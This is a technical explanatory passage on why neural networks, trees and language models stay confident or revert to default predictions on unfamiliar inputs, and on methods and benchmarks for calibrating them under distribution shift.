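Decision trees stay confident for a simpler reason, which *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) describes. A tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts, in each box, the class shares of the training examples there. The boxes at the edge of the data extend to infinity. If a tree's last split is at x = 1 and 88% of the training patients above it are sick, the tree predicts a 0.88 probability of sickness at x = 2, x = 18 and x = 18,000.

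Unlike the ReLU network's confidence, the tree's doesn't grow with distance, but it is 1 throughout an outer box if every training patient there is sick. A random forest averages many trees, which makes its predictions less extreme, but they are also constant beyond the outermost splits. A tree may also never split on the variable that makes an input unfamiliar. In the two-region example, a tree that doesn't split on age gives a child the same probabilities as an adult with the same readings.

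### A comparison in two dimensions

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on artificial data with known label probabilities. Each input was a point in the plane, and its label probabilities depended only on its distance from the origin. Four methods used ReLU networks: an ensemble of separately trained networks, an ensemble with a modified loss, a network that randomly switches off units when it predicts (Monte Carlo dropout), and evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a measure of its own uncertainty. The other two were nonparametric Bayesian models, which average over a very flexible family of label rules or distributions.

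Grefsrud and colleagues tested the methods at distances of 80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units from the origin, while most training points lay within 20 or 30 units, depending on the dataset. At the test distances, most of the network methods gave one class a probability of about 1 and estimated almost no uncertainty in that probability. Evidential deep learning gave noisy values around 0.9 on one dataset. Of the two Bayesian models, the Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 throughout. The Dirichlet process mixture was near 0.5 with little training data but drifted toward 1 as the data increased, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect was a numerical problem.

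The extreme predictions persisted across different network sizes, learning rates and other settings. Some settings produced less extreme probabilities far from the training data, but those networks had also learned the task badly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, an activation function with bounded output, sometimes increased uncertainty on distant inputs without reducing accuracy.

At 700 units, the formulas that generated the data make one class almost certain, so a prediction of 0.5 was not necessarily closer to the truth than an extreme one. In the outer part of the ordinary test data, the networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly on one dataset, while the Bayesian models were too cautious. The distant points are therefore a poor test of whether extreme probabilities are wrong.

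Grefsrud and colleagues provide a better test with an additional dataset, in which both classes have the same distribution and the correct probability is therefore 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of the two ensembles and the dropout network varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. Evidential deep learning gave 0.5 under some settings, but with almost no uncertainty about that value. All of this evidence comes from three simple two-dimensional datasets, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

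### Reversion to the best constant prediction

Kang and colleagues studied images and text. They compared a network's output with the best constant prediction, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For log loss, this is the class frequencies of the training set. For squared error, it is the average training label. For a network that predicts a normal distribution and trains on its log-likelihood, it is the normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training labels.

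They trained networks with these three losses on eight datasets. The shifts included photographs with added noise or blur, drawings and sketches of familiar objects, skin images from another country and product reviews by different users. For each test set they measured two quantities:

- **The OOD score** measures how easily a simple classifier can tell the test inputs from the training inputs. It is the average probability that this classifier gives to a test input's being a test input. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.
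- **The distance to the best constant prediction** is, for log loss, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's predicted probabilities to the class frequencies. With two balanced classes it is 0.92 bits for a prediction of 0.99, 0.19 bits for 0.75 and zero for 0.5.

The distance tended to fall as the OOD score rose, for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs could explain the result for log loss, where small scores give a nearly uniform prediction. But they would not explain why the networks that predicted a normal distribution gave a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs, as the best constant prediction requires.

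A weakness of the OOD score, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can be high even for inputs that resemble many training examples. Suppose a test set consists entirely of a group that makes up 10% of a huge training set. The density ratio, test over training, is 10 for that group, and a perfect classifier gives a score of 0.91. Yet the training set may contain thousands of examples from that group, in which case there is no reason for the network to be uncertain about them.

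The distance measure doesn't use the true labels, so a fall in distance doesn't show that the predictions improved. It is also informative only if the test sets have similar mixes of labels. The results for product reviews need particular caution because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have moved the predictions toward the class frequencies.

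### Shrinking features and constant biases

Kang and colleagues attribute the reversion to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (features) by a matrix of weights, then adds fixed numbers (biases). During training, the weights come to respond mainly to a few directions in which the features of the training inputs lie. The features of an unfamiliar input overlap less with these directions, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers, and the shrinkage builds up over the layers. The biases don't shrink because they don't depend on the input, so they increasingly determine the output.

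They checked these steps on rotated handwritten digits and on photographs with added noise. As the shift grew, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank, and the features overlapped less with the main directions of the weights. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They found similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

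Reversion can change the predicted label, just as shrinking toward unbalanced class frequencies can. Suppose a network with the 90/10 class frequencies used earlier has biases that give the common label log-odds of 2.2. If the features of a typical rare case contribute −5.2, the network gives the rare label a probability of 0.95. If an unfamiliar rare case produces features a tenth as large, they contribute −0.52, and the network gives the common label a probability of 0.84.

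Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about this mechanism in a simplified setting. It covers two-class ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps until they fit the training data, and inputs of length at most 1. If the network is deep and wide enough, each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction. If the features of shifted inputs have almost no component in that direction at some layer, the final output is small. The theorem doesn't prove that real shifted inputs have such features, but the paper's measurements support that hypothesis.

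A separate result covers a network with one bias added at the final layer. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or +1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the pattern. Adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to cause errors, moved a digit classifier's predictions away from the class frequencies and produced larger features. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs led to reversion, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, had the opposite effect. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. A shift that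 imitates a visual cue the network uses can thus make its features larger.

### How both results can hold

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by 1,000 also multiplies its output by 1,000. Suppose an unfamiliar image has almost no component in the directions that matter, and the network's log-odds are 0.2, which gives a confidence of 0.55. Multiplying every pixel value by 1,000 raises the log-odds to 200 and the confidence to practically 1. Kang and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by limiting the length of the inputs. Pixel values in real images are also bounded, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to bounded inputs.

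Hein and colleagues' own experiments contain evidence of both effects. They trained ordinary networks on four image collections and measured the average confidence on test images from the same collection and on images from others. They also multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence:

| Training collection | Chance level | Confidence, same collection | Confidence, other collections | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
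|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 9.9 |

Confidence fell on every other collection but stayed far above chance. Most of these images show classes the network was not trained on, so it has no correct label for them against which to judge that confidence.

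Limiting pixel values to the valid range doesn't guarantee low confidence either. When Hein and colleagues clipped the multiplied noise images to this range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. For CIFAR-10, the typical factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so these images are mostly white. A search for the most confident prediction near ordinary noise images also found confidences of 1.00 on all four networks. Valid images therefore include regions of extreme confidence, although shifts such as noise and sketches may seldom reach them.

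The number of input dimensions probably matters too. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, where a shift can change thousands of pixels in ways that the learned weights ignore. Grefsrud and colleagues' networks classified points in the plane and needed both coordinates to tell the classes apart, so moving a point far from the origin changed the quantities the networks relied on.

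Architecture also affects how a network extrapolates. Many networks use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values has almost no effect. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, the average output over random starting points stays bounded on every input if the network has at least one such layer. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In small experiments with finite networks, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off.

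A classifier whose output is bounded can still be very confident. For example, log-odds that level off at 10 give a confidence of 0.99995. Ziomek and colleagues also show that their guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Even with layer normalisation, other weights that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily large outputs.

Neither result shows that a network's confidence falls far enough. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives its chosen label 0.95 on familiar inputs and 0.76 on shifted ones, and spreads the rest evenly. To match the log loss of a uniform prediction on the shifted inputs, it would need 56% accuracy at 0.95 confidence but only 39% at 0.76. If it is right only 30% of the time, its log loss is still worse than that of a uniform prediction. The results also have little bearing on inputs that are rare in training but look ordinary, such as the children in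 the two-region example. If children produce much the same features as adults, the features don't shrink, and the network applies the adult rule with full confidence.

### Defaults in language models

Developers usually pretrain language models on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune them on a smaller set of examples of the desired responses. Because there are two stages, it is less obvious which constant prediction a language model should revert to. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it is the best constant prediction for the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, those that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The answer to each such example is hard to learn, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning the overall distribution of the answers.

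They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the first version, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, and those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

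If the models had reverted to the class frequencies of the whole fine-tuning set, the second model would have kept some probability on A and D. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples, those frequencies would be 12.5% each for A and D and 37.5% each for B and C. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between shift and confidence, because changing the answers to the unfamiliar examples changed the default. A default can also be harmful, because a model that falls back on B and C has a very high log loss when the answer is A.

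Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters scored −1.75 points on average. It could also decline to answer. When the penalty for declining was 3 points, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when there was no penalty, it increasingly declined.

The experiments differ from covariate shift because the test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions. Kang and colleagues measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered it, so a difficult question could count as unfamiliar even if its subject was common in the pretraining text.

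Later studies also found that unfamiliar examples matter. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The models learned these examples more slowly than others, and once they had learned them, they gave false answers more often. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) likewise found that unfamiliar knowledge in fine-tuning data can make models less truthful. These findings are about how often answers are wrong, so they support the importance of unfamiliar examples more than the specific claim about defaults.

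Pretrained language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word), show a similar pattern. Their best constant prediction is the frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that when the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was less confident, its predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies. They also identified individual units that move the output toward or away from the frequencies.

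Other units lower confidence with little effect on which token ranks first. They enlarge the model's internal features in directions that barely affect the output. The final layer normalisation then divides all the features by a larger number, which shrinks the scores of all tokens. In GPT-2 Small, one such unit slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues showed that a language model can learn to move toward a constant prediction when it is uncertain. They studied ordinary and repeated text, not shifted inputs, so their results don't show that a model does this whenever a text is unlike its training data.

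A model can also spread its probability over many answers and still write one that sounds confident. If all the fine-tuning examples give definite answers, the default is a distribution over definite answers, and any one of them reads as confident. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with open trivia questions, a model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model's use of the phrase didn't depend on how familiar a question was.

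More recent models also usually give wrong answers without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Using the wording to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct scored 0.56, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

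## Networks and forests built to return to chance level

An ordinary network's confidence may fall on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in its training or design guarantees this. One remedy is to make low confidence part of the training. Hein and colleagues mix noise images into every batch of training images and add a second term to the loss:

average log loss on training images + λ · average log of the highest class probability on noise images.

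The second term is lowest when the network gives all classes the same probability. With λ = 1, half of each batch is noise. Some of the noise images are training images with shuffled pixels, and the rest have random pixel values. Hein and colleagues blur all the noise images so that they have some of the smooth structure of real images.

Low confidence on the sampled noise images may not extend to other images close to them. The adversarial version of the method therefore searches around each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, and trains on that one instead. The search can change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where chance level is 0.10:

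| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most confident image near noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Objects of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Each method lowered confidence on the kind of image it used in training, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. Confidence also fell on house numbers but not on photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training images. Similarly, a digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters after ordinary training and 0.75 after adversarial training.

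The theorem that ReLU networks become certain far from the origin still applies to both methods. For CIFAR-10, a noise image typically had to be multiplied by 8 before the network reached 99.9% confidence, and adversarial training raised that factor to 45. For CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9. When Hein and colleagues clipped the multiplied images to valid pixel values, the adversarially trained networks were rarely overconfident for three of the four image collections, but the network trained on house numbers still had more than 95% confidence on half of the clipped images.

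### Why the extra data decide the result

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, use real inputs instead of noise. They add the log loss on an extra set of unlabelled inputs, with equal probability for every class as the target, and multiply it by λ. Write u(x) for the density of the extra inputs, f(y | x) for the network's prediction and K for the number of classes. At a given input x, the two parts of the loss add up to

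−Σ_y [p(x) p(y | x) + λ u(x)/K] log f(y | x).

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the sum is lowest when the predictions are proportional to the expression in brackets:

f(y | x) = [p(x) p(y | x) + λ u(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ u(x)].

The best prediction is the ordinary one where there are no extra inputs, and uniform where there are only extra inputs. Where both densities are zero, the loss doesn't depend on the prediction, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. Blurred noise and photographs of unfamiliar objects hardly overlap, which is consistent with the unchanged confidence in the last two rows of the table.

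In the two-region example, the extra set could be unlabelled records from the clinic, so that u(x) is the test density. Choi and colleagues use λ = 0.5 by default. If the adult rule is right for 99% of adults and 95% of children, the best confidence is 0.89 for adults and 0.53 for children. The robust bias-aware classifier also gave children 0.53, but here the mix of training data supplies the density ratio, so no one has to estimate it. The average log loss at the clinic is 0.56 bits, compared with 0.21 bits for the classifier that assigns everyone the same confidence. If the rule is right for only 60% of children, training with the extra set gives the lower loss, 0.60 bits compared with 1.21. Extra records from a clinic that treats only adults would leave the predictions for children unchanged.

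Choi and colleagues compared their method with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that minimises confidence on a single large collection of images chosen to differ from the training data. That collection is over 10,000 times the size of their own extra set, which held 5,000 images from a mixture of the familiar and unfamiliar images used in the test. They measured how often each method mistook a familiar image for an unfamiliar one, with the detection threshold set at a 95% true positive rate:

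| Training collection | Outlier Exposure, false alarms | Choi and colleagues, false alarms | Outlier Exposure, accuracy | Choi and colleagues, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 1.0% | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 2.6% | 75.7% | 71.2% |

The small, well-matched set worked much better than the huge general one, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on familiar images. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images were hard to distinguish from the familiar ones. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes used for training and the other half as the unfamiliar images, the false alarm rate was 67%, against 69% for an ordinary network, and accuracy on familiar images fell from 78% to 72%.

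The extra set may also contain familiar inputs. Under the formula, ordinary log loss only partly offsets the pressure toward low confidence on these inputs, although Choi and colleagues argue that it "cancels out" that pressure. If a familiar input is equally common in both sets and its label is certain, the confidence that minimizes the loss is 0.70 with ten classes and λ = 0.5.

Choi and colleagues prove that the best confidence on inputs in either set is never higher than the true probability of the most likely label. They also prove that a confidence threshold separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the loss is close enough to its minimum. The second result assumes noise-free labels, a smooth network, and separate neighbourhoods for the two kinds of input. Both guarantees cover only inputs that the extra data represent, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that each new test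 distribution requires separate fine-tuning.

### Densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The same formula can be part of the classifier itself rather than something that training may or may not reach. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, fit one density to the training inputs, p(x | in), and another to a broad collection of other inputs, p(x | out). With M classes, the prediction is

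p(y | x) = [p_net(y | x) p(x | in) + (λ/M) p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)],

where p_net is the output of an ordinary network and λ is now the prior odds that an input comes from outside. Training fits the network and both densities together.

The choice of density model matters because some powerful image models assign high density to images unlike any they were trained on. Meinke and Hein use a mixture of 100 Gaussians for each density, since a Gaussian's behaviour far from its centre is known exactly. Their guarantee requires every Gaussian in the outside mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the inside mixture. Far from the data, the inside density then approaches zero much faster than the outside density, so the prediction approaches a uniform distribution over the classes.

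The blood-measurement network from the discussion of ReLU networks can illustrate this. Suppose the inside density is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the outside density is one with standard deviation 2, both are centred at zero, and λ is 0.1:

| Measurement | Network's probability of disease | Weight on the network | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
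| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

For any ε > 0, the general theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/M. One can use the centres and widths of the fitted Gaussians to calculate such a distance. In the example, no label can have a probability above 0.51 once the measurement is more than about 4.3 from zero, even if the network itself is completely certain.

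A second result limits the confidence over a whole ball of inputs. Every point within distance R of an input is at most R closer to each inside centre and at most R further from each outside centre. This puts an upper limit on the inside density and a lower limit on the outside density throughout the ball, and the two limits together bound the confidence. Meinke and Hein searched for confident predictions in balls around noise images where their own classifier's confidence was provably below 1.1/M. For every rival method they tested, the search found an image, on at least one dataset, that the method scored as more familiar than a typical test image. Testing individual noise images would have missed these failures.

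The guarantee is weakest for inputs close to the training data, where covariate shift often occurs. If a child's readings are almost the same as an adult's, their inside density is high, so the formula barely changes the network's confidence. The guarantee also depends on how well the distance measures similarity. Meinke and Hein adapt the distance to how the training images vary, but it still compares pixels, and two photographs of the same object can differ in most of their pixels.

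The formula also assumes that labels outside the training distribution are evenly distributed. If the risk of disease keeps rising with the blood measurement and the network's prediction of 0.95 at a measurement of 4 is correct, changing that prediction to 0.52 raises the expected log loss from 0.27 to 0.95 bits. Meinke and Hein point out that the classifier's decisions stay the same even if the outside data belong to the original task.

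### Gaussian-process outputs and feature collapse

SNGP, which Liu and colleagues motivate with the minimax argument, measures how familiar an input is inside the network itself. An ordinary output layer multiplies the features by weights, so its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, whether or not training examples are nearby. SNGP replaces this layer with a Gaussian process, a model that treats the score as a random function whose values at nearby points are strongly correlated.

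Before training, the score at every point has mean 0 and the same variance. Each training example reduces the variance nearby. With a starting variance of 1, the kernel exp(−d²/2) and a single noiseless example, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. The mean score returns to 0 as the distance grows, so a two-class prediction approaches 50/50.

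The variance itself lowers the confidence as well. If the log-odds have mean m and variance v, the average probability is close to that of log-odds

m / √(1 + πv/8).

With a mean of 3, the confidence falls from 0.95 at a variance of 0 to 0.93 at a variance of 1 and 0.79 at a variance of 10, but the predicted label stays the same.

An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training examples, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of their number. Liu and colleagues approximate it with a fixed layer of random cosine features followed by trainable weights. They then approximate the uncertainty in those weights by a normal distribution, so the network needs only one pass to make a prediction. Cosines don't fade with distance, so the random features weaken the return to chance level far from the data. With 1,024 features, the computed similarity between two very distant points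 typically differs by about 0.03 from the exact value of zero.

The uncertainty also depends on how many training examples lie nearby. Suppose one feature is 1 for children and 0 for adults, its weight has a prior variance of 10, and the predicted probabilities for children are around 0.6. The weight's posterior variance is 10 with no children in the training data, 1.7 with two and 0.02 with 200. This is close to the ideal, in which confidence grows with the evidence, provided that the hidden layers represent children and adults differently.

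They may not do so, because of a problem called feature collapse. A network trained to separate two labels can discard any difference between inputs that doesn't help with that task. If age hardly affects the diagnosis among the adults who make up 98% of the training data, the hidden layers may map a child and an adult with the same blood reading to the same point. A Gaussian process on top of those layers then assigns the child the same low uncertainty as the adult.

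To prevent this, Liu and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. Their method is meant for networks of residual blocks, each of which adds a learned change g(x) to its input x. Suppose that for any two inputs a distance d apart, the changes g adds differ by at most αd, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality, the block's outputs are then between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart, so the block can't map distinct inputs to the same point.

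Over many blocks, however, the two limits move far apart. The table shows the range for ten blocks:

| α | Smallest possible distance, relative to the input | Largest possible distance, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

A small α gives a meaningful guarantee but limits what the network can learn, because each block can change its input only slightly. The result also assumes that the hidden layers have as many dimensions as the input, but networks usually compress their inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving distances exactly is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and they aim for approximate preservation with a looser limit. The guarantee against feature collapse is therefore more a design principle than a property of the networks people train.

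In an example with two crescent-shaped classes and a separate group of unfamiliar points, the network had low confidence near the unfamiliar group only when it combined SNGP's two changes, spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process output layer. With spectral normalisation alone, the hidden layers kept the groups apart, but the ordinary output layer remained confident away from the training data. With a Gaussian process alone, confidence fell in some places but stayed high near the unfamiliar group, because the hidden layers had mapped it close to familiar points.

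Preserving distance helps only if the distance reflects the differences that matter. Suppose each patient has 20 independent measurements, including age, each with standard deviation 1. Two random adults are typically about 6.3 units apart. A child who is three standard deviations below the average adult age but otherwise similar is about 6.9 units from a random adult, only 10% further, even though the other measurements may mean something very different in a child.

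### Uncertainty in the last layer only

In 2020, Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues analysed a simpler change, which keeps the ReLU features, treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, and averages the predictions over plausible weights. Suppose that far to the right of the training data, the slope of the log-odds of disease has a mean of 0.5 per unit across plausible networks and a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope is positive with probability 0.84. As the measurement grows, each network's predicted probability of disease approaches 0 or 1, and the average approaches 0.84.

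This keeps the confidence away from 1 but doesn't return it to chance level, because the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds grow at the same rate. More training data can also weaken the protection. If the extra data reduces the standard deviation of the slope to 0.1, the average approaches 0.9999997. A Gaussian process with a kernel that fades with distance avoids this, because training examples provide almost no information about the slope far away from them.

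### Gaussian kernels in place of the outer cells

Dey and colleagues keep the regions into which an already trained forest or ReLU network divides the input space, but replace what it predicts in each one. They call the results kernel density forests and kernel density networks. The newest version, which Dey, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, works as follows:

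1. Find the regions that contain training examples and fit a Gaussian to each one. Examples in similar regions also contribute, with less weight. In a forest, two regions are similar if most trees put them in the same final box. In a network, they are similar if mostly the same units are active.
2. For a new input, find the most similar region r. The estimated density of class y is the share of that class's training examples that lie in r, multiplied by the height of r's Gaussian at the input.
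3. Add a small constant, b/log n, to the density of every class, where n is the number of training examples.
4. Multiply each density by the class's frequency in the training set and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Close to the data, the Gaussian is much larger than the constant, and the prediction is roughly the share of each class in the region. Far away, the Gaussian is close to zero and the constants dominate. The constants are the same for every class, so the prediction depends only on the class frequencies.

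For example, suppose a forest has 1,000 training patients, half of them sick, and its outermost region contains 88 sick patients and 12 healthy ones. The Gaussian there has width 1 and the constant is 0.0001. At a distance of 3 widths from the centre, the Gaussian's height is 0.0044. The density is 0.00088 for sick patients and 0.00021 for healthy ones, including the constant, so the probability of disease is 0.81. At other distances the probabilities are:

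| Distance from the centre, in widths | Ordinary forest | Kernel density forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Without the constant, the probability would stay at 0.88 at any distance, because both class densities shrink by the same factor. The constant matters even more in an earlier version of the method, which gave each class its own Gaussians, because the ratio between two vanishing Gaussians can grow without limit and make the prediction almost certain.

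When the classes are unbalanced, the fallback can again change the predicted label. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients are sick, and the same region still contains 88 sick and 12 healthy patients, the probability of disease drops below one half about 3.4 widths from the centre.

Dey and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the class frequencies as the distance from all training examples goes to infinity, as long as the widths of the Gaussians are bounded. Unlike Meinke and Hein's theorem, this result gives no distance at which the prediction is close to its limit. Dey and colleagues argue that no such guarantee could hold for every training distribution, and rely on experiments instead.

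Choosing the constant is difficult in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a typical draw from a Gaussian lies about ten standard deviations from the centre, where the density is e⁵⁰ times lower than at the peak. The constant must be smaller than the density there, or familiar inputs would also get chance-level predictions. As Dey and colleagues reply, the density still falls with distance from the centre, but the constant must also lie between the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and both can be extremely small.

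For images, a pretrained encoder runs first, and the method is applied only to the last layers. This keeps the computation manageable but makes the method vulnerable to feature collapse.

### Simulations and unlabelled test points

In the 2022 version, Dey and colleagues tested the method on five artificial two-class problems in the plane. The training points lay in a square, and the predictions were examined in a larger square around it. Outside the training square, ordinary forests and networks were overconfident, while the kernel versions predicted probabilities close to 0.5. The kernel versions also classified points like those in the training data better than the original models did when training sets were small, but the original models were as good or better when training sets were large.

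They also ran an experiment with 126 people. Away from the examples, participants' answers drifted to about 0.5, much like the kernel versions' predictions. People seem to find it natural to fall back to chance in such a task, but the experiment can't show that this is correct, because the problems don't define a true rule for labelling points in the surrounding area. The 2025 version omits the experiment.

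Dey and colleagues also tested the models on 45 real tabular datasets. They scaled each dataset so that the training point furthest from the origin was at distance 1, then sampled test points at random from spheres with radii of 1 to 5. They measured the average gap between a model's highest predicted probability and the frequency of the most common class. The kernel versions had a much smaller gap than the original models and similar or better accuracy on familiar data. Two standard calibration methods improved calibration on familiar data but did not reduce the gap outside it.

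They used the same measure on images. The next table shows the gap for networks trained on CIFAR-10, together with their accuracy on that collection:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Kernel density network | Adversarial noise training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| House numbers | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
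| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The kernel density network did best on both collections of real images and lost little accuracy. Adversarial noise training had the smallest gap on noise but the largest on the two image collections. In Hein and colleagues' own experiments, however, it had considerably lowered confidence on house numbers. Dey and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to differences in architecture and data.

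A model that always predicts the class frequencies would get a perfect score on this measure. This is reasonable for house numbers, because none of the CIFAR-10 classes is correct. It is less clearly reasonable for the points on the spheres, because some might have had a predictable label. Nobody labelled those points, so one can't calculate accuracy or log loss there.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs in a simulation does not measure performance under drift, where the inputs change gradually and still have correct labels. A classifier with 0.99 confidence on every familiar input and 0.98 on every unfamiliar one separates the two perfectly. But its log loss on the unfamiliar inputs could be much worse or much better than a uniform prediction's, depending on how often it is right.

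One of the 2025 experiments shows how lower confidence could help detect shifted images but worsen predictions on them. Dey and colleagues trained a network to tell circles from rectangles in images where every shape had the same brightness, then varied the brightness. The original network stayed confident, while the kernel density network became less confident the more the brightness changed. Changing the brightness doesn't change the shape, so if the original network still recognised the shapes, its confidence was justified and the more cautious predictions had a higher log loss. Dey and colleagues describe the original network as overconfident, but they report the average confidence on these images and not how often the predictions were right.

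## Benchmarks of calibration and accuracy under drift

Testing whether lower confidence improves predictions on shifted inputs requires correct labels for those inputs. Corrupted images are the most common source of such labeled data. CIFAR-10-C, for example, contains the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, fog and other distortions at five intensities. The original labels stay correct because the distortions don't change which object is in the image.

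Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues made such images a standard test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty under increasing shift and found that good calibration on clean data did not reliably carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on clean data, worked well there and under mild shifts but fell behind other methods as the shift increased. Deep ensembles of separately trained networks performed best under shift on most measures.

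### SNGP on clean and corrupted images

Liu and colleagues used the same design to test SNGP, the network with a Gaussian process as its output layer. The table compares it with an ordinary network and with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Each pair of numbers gives the result on clean images, then on corrupted ones, and log loss is in bits:

| Images | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
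|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.8% / 79.0% | 0.028 / 0.153 | 0.26 / 1.50 |
| | SNGP | 95.7% / 79.3% | 0.017 / 0.099 | 0.21 / 1.07 |
| | Ensemble | 96.4% / 80.4% | 0.011 / 0.092 | 0.18 / 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.4% / 55.0% | 0.107 / 0.258 | 1.36 / 3.84 |
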